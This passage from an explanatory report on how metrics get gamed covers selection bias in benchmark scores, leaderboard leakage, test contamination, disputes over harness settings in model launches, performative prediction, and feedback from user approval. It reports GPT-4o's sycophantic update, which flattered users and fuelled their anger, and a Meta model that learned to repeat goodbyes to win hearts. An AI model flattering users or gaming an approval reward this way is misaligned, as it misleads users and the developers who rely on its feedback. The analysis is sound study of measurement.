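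Let Φ(x) be the chance that a normally distributed error is smaller than x standard errors. If the errors are independent, all twenty are smaller than x with probability Φ(x)²⁰. This probability is one half when Φ(x) = 0.966, which happens at x = 1.82, so the best reading is as likely as not to be more than 18 points too high. The average is slightly larger than this midpoint:

E[best reading] − truth = 10 × ∫ x d(Φ(x)²⁰) ≈ 10 × 1.87 ≈ 19 points

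The team would typically announce about 69% for a model whose true score is 50%, even though all twenty measurements were fair and nobody falsified anything.

| Variants tried | Average excess, 25 questions each | Average excess, 2,500 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 32 points | 3.2 points |

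The excess grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the standard error, so using a larger test reduces it far more than trying fewer variants. The excess also shrinks if all variants answer the same questions, because an easy set then raises all twenty scores together and doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half, to about 9 points.

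Real variants differ in quality, which is why teams compare them. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the measurement error. On average, the top-scoring of twenty variants then scores about 26 points above the mean, and half of that gap is real. The team has found a model about 13 points better than its typical variant, which is good engineering. But the model's measured score is also about 13 points too high, so the team games the metric if it publishes that score as an estimate of the model's ability. Private testing on a public leaderboard, the practice at issue in the dispute over Chatbot Arena, makes this easy because readers never learn how many other variants the team tested.

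The team can correct this by testing the winner alone on new questions and reporting that score. The same correction works for any noisy metric, provided the second measurement's errors are independent of the first's.

Fresh questions, however, remove only the excess that came from luck. A variant's score can be written as M = G + T + noise, where G is the ability the test should measure and T is what the variant gains from quirks of this test. If the question writer tends to make the right option the longest, a variant that tends to pick long options will also do well on the next 25 questions by the same writer. Selection favours a high T as well as a lucky error, and someone has to build the test differently to expose T.

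The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, produced a clear case of this while preparing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then ran them on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. Repeating the first game a hundred times would have confirmed the 97.1%, but would not have shown that the harness didn't help in the second.

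### How a hidden test set leaks

A team usually spends months checking a score, changing something and testing again, rather than trying twenty finished variants and stopping. Each score gives the team a little information about the test set, even if only the organisers ever see the questions and answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far a team can game its score, using a simulated attack on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants upload predictions for a set of hidden labels. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the labels, and the rest decide the final ranking. The simulated contest had 12,000 labels, each 0 or 1, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard.

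The attacker ignores the task and uploads files of random zeros and ones. About half of these files score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and takes their majority vote on each label.

With 800 uploads, for example, each of the 400 kept files is right on about 2,025 of the 4,000 public labels on average, instead of 2,000. On any one label, about 202.5 of the kept files are therefore expected to be right, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that more than 200 are right, giving a correct majority, is about 60%, so the combined file scores about 60% on the public board although it contains no knowledge of the subject. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives the general result that with k uploads and n public labels, the advantage over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Four times as many uploads would bring the attacker to about 69%.

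The final file is still no more accurate than chance on the other 8,000 labels, because the leaderboard revealed nothing about them. A second, private ranking exposes the attack for the same reason. Blum and Hardt later designed a leaderboard that reveals less.

Some honest entrants tune their models to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest about the Higgs boson with almost 2,000 participants. One team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led that leaderboard but finished eighth. The curve of its public score has a sharp peak that is missing from its private score curve. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner's first place was secure, but the second and third entrants could have swapped places.

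*MLE-bench* (2024), OpenAI's benchmark for AI agents, ranks agents by the private leaderboards of old Kaggle contests because its researchers found that some submissions had overfit to the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the widest gaps between public and private scores. It also mentions that Kaggle lists each entrant by the submission with the highest public score. This rule produces a small best-of-N bias on every public leaderboard.

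Eighth out of almost 2,000 is still a very good result, and evidence from many contests suggests less overfitting than the attack would imply. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Results from MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines, are harder to interpret. According to *MS MARCO* (2021), the system that led the public board, which used 5,793 queries, had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the measure. A leader can only keep its place or fall, and a ranking based on 45 queries is noisy, so a fall of two or three places is weak evidence that anyone had fitted the public queries.

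### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

The strongest evidence on the effects of reusing test sets comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers across the field chose their methods by accuracy on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If repeated use of a test set makes its scores less reliable, the effect should appear in these two.

For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed CIFAR-10's original collection procedure as closely as they could to gather new images, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. The group's larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

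The pattern of these drops is evidence against adaptive overfitting, even though the drops themselves look like the result of a decade of gaming. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost some of their lead on the new test, because they had benefited from more years of choices made on the old one. Instead, their lead grew. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. For example, if a model with 90% on the old CIFAR-10 test lost 10 points, a model with 95% would lose only 6.5.

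The drop also seems too large to have come from overfitting by selecting models that scored well by chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 95% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points. The best of a thousand equally accurate models would score only about 0.7 points too high. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were sensitive to minute differences between the old images and the new ones. On this evidence, the old test sets still ranked models correctly after years of reuse, but the scores overstated how well the models would do on slightly different pictures.

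Reuse probably did so little harm because the conditions of the attack were absent. The test sets were large, people were trying to solve the task, and their models tended to resemble one another. Picking the best of many similar models inflates the score less, as it did with the twenty variants. Kaggle entrants also know that a private ranking will decide the contest, so overfitting would lower their final rank.

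These conditions don't all hold when a company announces a language model. Some of its benchmarks have a few dozen items, and often no private ranking follows the announcement. Teams ordinarily set aside separate data for development and check their scores on it daily. This becomes gaming when a team uses a test to guide development, then publishes its score on that test as if the model had never been evaluated on it before. Neither the image studies nor the contests measured how common this is among such companies.

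### Contamination and training on lookalikes

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text from the web, where benchmark questions also appear. They therefore can't assume, as the image researchers could, that the test items were not in the training data. A model may recall an answer it saw in training, in which case a test of reasoning measures its memory instead.

Teams often game a score this way without intending to. Searching the training data for known test items and removing them is ordinary engineering, but a team that finds the overlap and publishes its score without mentioning it is gaming. By the definition used here, a team that never checked is also gaming if contamination raised its score, though that doesn't imply it meant to.

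Rebuilding the test is a remedy here too. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new set, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of the problem. In the image studies, by contrast, nearly every model lost accuracy but the ranking stayed the same. When only some families lose accuracy, the ranking changes, so comparisons between models become less reliable as well as the scores.

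By 2026 the more worrying possibility was that a team could game a benchmark without any leaked test items. The two earlier ARC benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ask the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The foundation kept the official test grids private, but a company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this loop can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most of the space the private puzzles are drawn from.

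The foundation believes that this happened to both benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is one observation from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files represent colours by numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta.

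This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC data, but not that it included the private puzzles. Public ARC puzzles had been available since 2019, and the model could have learned the code from those. The observation also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added. If the model did train on lookalike puzzles, a fresh private set drawn in the same way would not reveal it, because the gain is part of T. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

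OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges a concern that exposure to old flaws may have affected the results. The company built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
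|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

These drops could come partly from contamination and partly from the recent flaws being harder to exploit, and a model's two scores don't separate these causes. The recent version does show that Astra's lead over Sol doesn't rest only on remembered exploits, and OpenAI reports that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Measuring contamination would require old and new items of known relative difficulty, which even careful organisers struggle to establish. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set that it uses for commercial models. A higher score on the public games could therefore look normal under the first description but suggest contamination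 under the second.

### What a team runs and what it reports

Even if the test items are new and nobody has picked out a lucky result, the team must still decide how long the model may think, which prompt and tools it gets, how many attempts count, and which models it is compared with.

A team can exaggerate its model's lead by counting more attempts per task for it than for a rival. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with four, while Sol scores 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing the models at the same number of attempts is fair, and users may well allow four. Comparing Astra's 99.2% with Sol's 55.9% would stretch a lead of about 31 points to 43. Leech and colleagues describe a related habit of tuning rival models less carefully than one's own, which makes a new model look better without changing it.

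A team can also inflate its score through its choice of prompt. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra received a message resembling the one in Codex, its coding product, with advice such as to avoid excessive test files. OpenAI adds that it did not optimise this message for the benchmark. Using the prompt that customers will get is reasonable. But if a team tried fifty prompts and kept the best, best-of-N selection would again inflate the score, and the winning prompt might suit only that benchmark.

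The footnotes also state that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how long the model reasons. Taking the maximum over six settings biases the score slightly upward even if all six are equally good. Whether this is gaming depends on whether customers can choose the highest-scoring setting, and on how much of that setting's lead over the others was luck.

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Emily Forlini of Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several figures had changed. The rate at which Astra made things up on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Sol's result on the recent ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which OpenAI said came from a reasoning level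 that customers could not buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version, software and run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures gave its best estimate of available performance.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw the changes as a case of "benchmaxxing", which means repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes their complaint that OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of items in the internal test. If the test had 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and a second run could plausibly produce a rate near 2%, which would not be plausible with 5,000 items. TNW also reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, replied that scores routinely shift in the last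 hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

The record does not show that OpenAI searched for flattering numbers. The changes to Astra's hallucination rate and the rivals' mathematics scores mostly favoured OpenAI at first, but the company later reversed them fully or partly, and two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up. OpenAI's table also includes tests that Astra loses. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. It would be stronger evidence of gaming if a company left out tests that its model lost, or tested a different build from the one it released, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4 in 2025.

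### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute about ARC-AGI-3 began before Astra and concerns a much larger difference. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained why the company considered Sol's official leaderboard score of 7.8% misleading. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the private reasoning and summarise a long record, which is called *compaction*. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

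François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, partly accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he distinguished harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about its format, from general settings open to every customer. He considered the settings acceptable if the tester clearly states them and the cost, though he saw "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own. This was a change of emphasis from April, when the foundation had intended to use no harness for official scores beyond a short common prompt.

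When Astra appeared on 3 September, the foundation published results under two conditions. Its *Standard harness* gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* keeps the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, as the model's maker intended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games.

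| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's post reports the 99.9%. The draft that Forlini received before publication had 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, so the change may reflect the rule of printing the best of the six. The foundation's policy is to use a single run for each setting rather than an average, and the two highest effort levels scored below the third. Luck could easily explain a difference of 1.3 points, but not the 37-point gap between the harnesses, which appears in some form at every effort level.

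The scoring rule may exaggerate that difference. A model's score on each level of a game is the square of the ratio of the human action count to its own. A model that needs 25% more actions than the human baseline gets only 64% of the credit, and it gets none for levels it doesn't finish. A score of 62.7% could therefore reflect extra actions, unfinished levels, or both.

OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The results support the second claim. The harness built at Duke worked in one game and failed completely in another, whereas Astra scored at least 96.7% overall with the adapter at every level of effort. The adapter runs were 34% to 60% cheaper than the Standard runs at the same effort. Human testers could remember their thinking between moves, so letting a model keep its reasoning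 arguably makes its test more like theirs.

The foundation replies that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, in which the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it, but outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had linked the launch to the arrival of AGI, but the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

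Live Science says the adapter is inaccessible to rival developers. TNW points out that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, because a customer can turn the settings on for an OpenAI model, but Anthropic would need equivalent features for its own.

The 99.9% by itself is therefore hard to call gaming. The settings that raise Astra's score also improve what a customer can get from it. But they give Astra an advantage when the score is used to compare the models themselves, because its competitors did not receive the same settings.

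The plainer fault in OpenAI's table is that it compares scores obtained under different conditions. It lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the foundation's own harness, and the footnote explains only Astra's conditions. Yet in July OpenAI had advised people comparing models to rely on tests with reasoning retained and compaction enabled, and its own experiment had shown that these settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still an eightfold increase over the previous model.

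This kind of dispute will be harder to settle if companies move more of the harness behind the interface that customers use to reach a model, because outside testers will no longer be able to switch a feature off to see what it contributes. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind that interface. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

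## How does feedback in a deployed system distort a metric?

A deployed system's decisions affect the data later used to judge it. On a benchmark, a model's answers don't change the questions it gets next, so a team can check the score on fresh questions. A bank, by contrast, learns about defaults only from people it lent to, at interest rates its own model suggested. If the bank uses those loan records to judge the model and train the next version, a metric computed from them can become a worse measure of what it was meant to track, even if nobody tries to cheat.

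The change that a prediction or ranking causes in the world, and so in later data, is its *performative effect*. It can occur without anyone deliberately adapting to the system. A borrower may default because the interest rate was too high, without knowing that a model set the rate. Other people know or guess the system's rule and change the data it receives to get a better result. Keeping the rule secret may slow them down, but it doesn't prevent defaults caused by high interest rates.

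### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. They let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people make decisions with that model. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

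PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point, including its outcome, and ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the outcomes they are compared with. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it generates, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

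Suppose a bank forecasts the number of defaults per hundred loans and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The extra interest pushes some borrowers into default, so the average number of defaults is 10 plus half the forecast. After each round, the bank retrains by using the average it just observed as its next forecast.

| Round | Forecast | Average outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
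| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A forecast of 20 defaults is stable because it produces 20 defaults. Anyone who judged the bank's risk management by forecast accuracy would see improvement every round, while defaults doubled from 10 to 20. The bank presumably wanted its loans repaid, so the metric improved as the outcome it cared about got worse, even though every borrower and employee behaved honestly.

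Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures the performative effect as the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error must rise as the model moves away from the best fit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to the stable point. If each extra predicted default caused 1.5 more defaults, the forecasts would run 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing until the bank predicted that every borrower would default.

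A forecast can also cause the outcome that makes it wrong. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Similarly, a traffic app that sends every driver down a road it has just reported as empty would fill that road and make the report wrong.

If any one of the conditions fails, one can construct a case in which retraining never converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats that convergence is then no longer guaranteed. Retraining may still converge. But neural networks generally don't have a loss with the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

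For the bank, the stable point and the optimal point are both 20, provided outcomes vary around their average by the same amount whatever the forecast. The two points differ when the forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1. The model forecasts this chance as 0.5 + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

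With μ and ε both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower mean squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because its higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. When a model predicts people's behaviour, minimising performative risk could favour a system that makes them more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

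The two points lie close together when the performative effect is small compared with the curvature of the loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the points can otherwise be far apart, and develop ways to minimise performative risk directly. These methods would not help the bank, because its forecast of 20 already has the lowest performative risk. Its problem is that forecasting error leaves out the harm done by the defaults.

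### Patrols that find crime where they look

The bank's forecast changed the number of defaults. A forecast can also leave the outcome alone and change only which outcomes people record.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Each colour stands for an area of a city, and its share of the balls is that area's predicted share of crime. Each day, a random draw from the urn picks the area an officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer is unbiased and finds crime at the true rate, but only in the area visited.

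If two areas have equal crime rates, the system does not detect it. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the patrols between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols end up in the area with 11%. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would have put 52.4% of them in that area.

In a simplified version, a department redistributes its many officers each month in proportion to the crime found in each area the month before. An officer in the area with 11% finds a tenth more crime than one in the other area, so the ratio of officers in that area to officers in the other grows by a tenth every month. If the split starts even, the area with 11% has 72% of the officers after ten months and 99% after four years. The exploit in the coding example spread through training by the same arithmetic. The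 urn changes more slowly because old balls stay in it, but it approaches the same result.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen area. In both cases, the urn converged to sending it 100% of patrols. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial prediction program, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

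They then discarded some of the discoveries before updating the forecast. If 90% of patrols went to one area, they threw away 90% of the crimes found there. The proportions in the urn then approached the correct shares, which confirmed that uneven sampling had caused the drift.

All of this evidence comes from models and simulations, so it shows that the updating rule can produce a runaway loop, but not how far any police department's patrols have drifted. Real departments also receive reports from residents, including residents of areas without patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove the error, although their formula suggests that reports can make it fairly small. If reports and discoveries count equally, the area with 11% gets 53.6% of patrols instead of the 52.4% that would match its share of crime. The Oakland figures become about 60% instead of 56.7%, and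 66% instead of 61.0%. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the police are. If people report more when officers are nearby, the reports become part of the loop.

### People who adapt to a known rule

The feedback loop in Oakland could run without anyone understanding the forecast. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people who do understand the rule used to judge them. In its game, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant may change his data before the Jury applies the rule. The Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus the cost of any change. He therefore changes his data only if doing so gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

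Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books. Each extra book costs a family 0.04, and families will spend less than 2 to get in, so they will buy at most 49 books. If the school announces a threshold of 100, every family with at least 51 books buys enough to get in. If it announces 149 instead, families with 100 or more buy what they need and families with 99 or fewer give up, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

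The stricter threshold restores the school's accuracy, but families with between 100 and 148 books must now buy books that perhaps nobody will read. Families also differ in what they can afford. If a book costs a richer family only 0.02, a richer family with 50 books can buy 99 more and get in, so no single threshold sorts both richer and poorer families correctly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which making a classifier more accurate against strategic behaviour increased the burden on people and the unfairness between them.

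Hardt and colleagues show how to efficiently find a suitable threshold when the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does with books. They prove that, for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed only a little, even if the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs.

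Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction where D(θ) is the data after everyone has adapted to the classifier θ. The Jury's best rule is the performatively optimal one, and repeated retraining gets close to it if people's responses are mild enough.

Both frameworks can describe people who really improve, but strategic classification usually leaves them out. The Jury's score compares its decision with the Contestant's *original* data, so a parent who buys books and reads them with the child counts as gaming. This is reasonable for spam but less so for loans, because an applicant who lowers his recorded debt by paying it off becomes a safer borrower, unlike one who moves it into a relative's name.

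The bank could distinguish gaming from improvement by tracking how often applicants default after they adapt. Suppose 20% of applicants with high recorded debt default, compared with 10% of those with low recorded debt. After the bank publishes its rule, some applicants with high recorded debt reduce it. A 20% default rate among them would mean the change was gaming, 10% would mean it was improvement, and 15% would suggest a mixture. The comparison is fair only if the applicants who adapted would otherwise have defaulted as often as the rest of their group, which is doubtful if the most careful ones adapt first.

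*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* defines two indices based on the distinction. The first is the most a participant can raise the metric per unit of welfare lost. The second is the welfare lost when a given share of participants game the metric. Calculating either requires some direct measurement of welfare, which is hard to get where people rely on a metric.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

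Social media platforms have both kinds of feedback. Their rankings affect which posts people have the chance to click on, and people who write posts learn what the rankings promote. Thomas and Uminsky quote Google's reasoning that longer viewing on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". But Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued that counting viewing time favored conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

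*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The extension kept them from seeing the ranked feed first.

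The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| Users' rating | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
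| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Yet the users in this study only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Time and clicks therefore overstated how well the ranking gave people what they said they wanted, especially in politics.

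Users' stated preferences are also a metric. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore satisfy users better while showing them less from people they disagree with.

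The study recorded each feed at one moment, so it measures the gap between engagement and what users say they want, but not whether feedback widens that gap over time. Writers may come to produce more of what the ranking promotes, and users may follow accounts it recommended. Both changes would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so comparing the two would understate the ranking's total effect.

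### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots collect more explicit approval from users, which developers can use as a reward in training. They can use votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena in the same way. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

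OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

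OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared a weakness with the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if its advice has become worse. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded positively, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

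Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed, because the company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures that separate their effect from that of the other changes. Besides user feedback, the failure involved a reward that shaped the model during training and a team's decision to release it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and does not describe training a successor on the update's ratings. The episode is therefore evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer once, but it doesn't show a feedback loop that grows stronger with each round.

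### Hearts and beliefs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment at Meta that measured how far training on users' approval can raise that approval. The researchers measured approval by the hearts that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train versions of a Llama 3 model. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

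The moderate version increased hearts by 9.7% and the aggressive one by 28%. Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per ten thousand messages. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, but both scores fell in the offline comparison, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The researchers considered the moderate version a good balance.

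When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly, so training had probably reinforced goodbyes because they attract hearts whatever the quality of the answer before them. The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but more hearts may not have meant more satisfaction. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They had observed this correlation before any model was trained to collect hearts, and it might not hold after such training.

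Random assignment makes this strong evidence about one round of feedback, but the evidence doesn't show what would happen if Meta kept training each new model on the latest hearts.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study the whole feedback loop. They suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people. In their mathematical model, one chatbot gives the beliefs of N − 1 people a weight of λ₁, and they give its answers a weight of λ₂. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so people count their own evidence again when the chatbot repeats it.

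Each trip around the circle multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the influence of old evidence fades and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, that influence grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 users, this happens once λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1. Agreement between the chatbot and its users would then be a poor metric of how often either is right.

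Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. The drops are consistent with the hypothesis, though a new version may also attract different users or tasks. People who talk about a narrower range of things also have not necessarily come to believe anything false. Meta's study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, while this one comes closer to the long-term question.

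### When feedback stays weak

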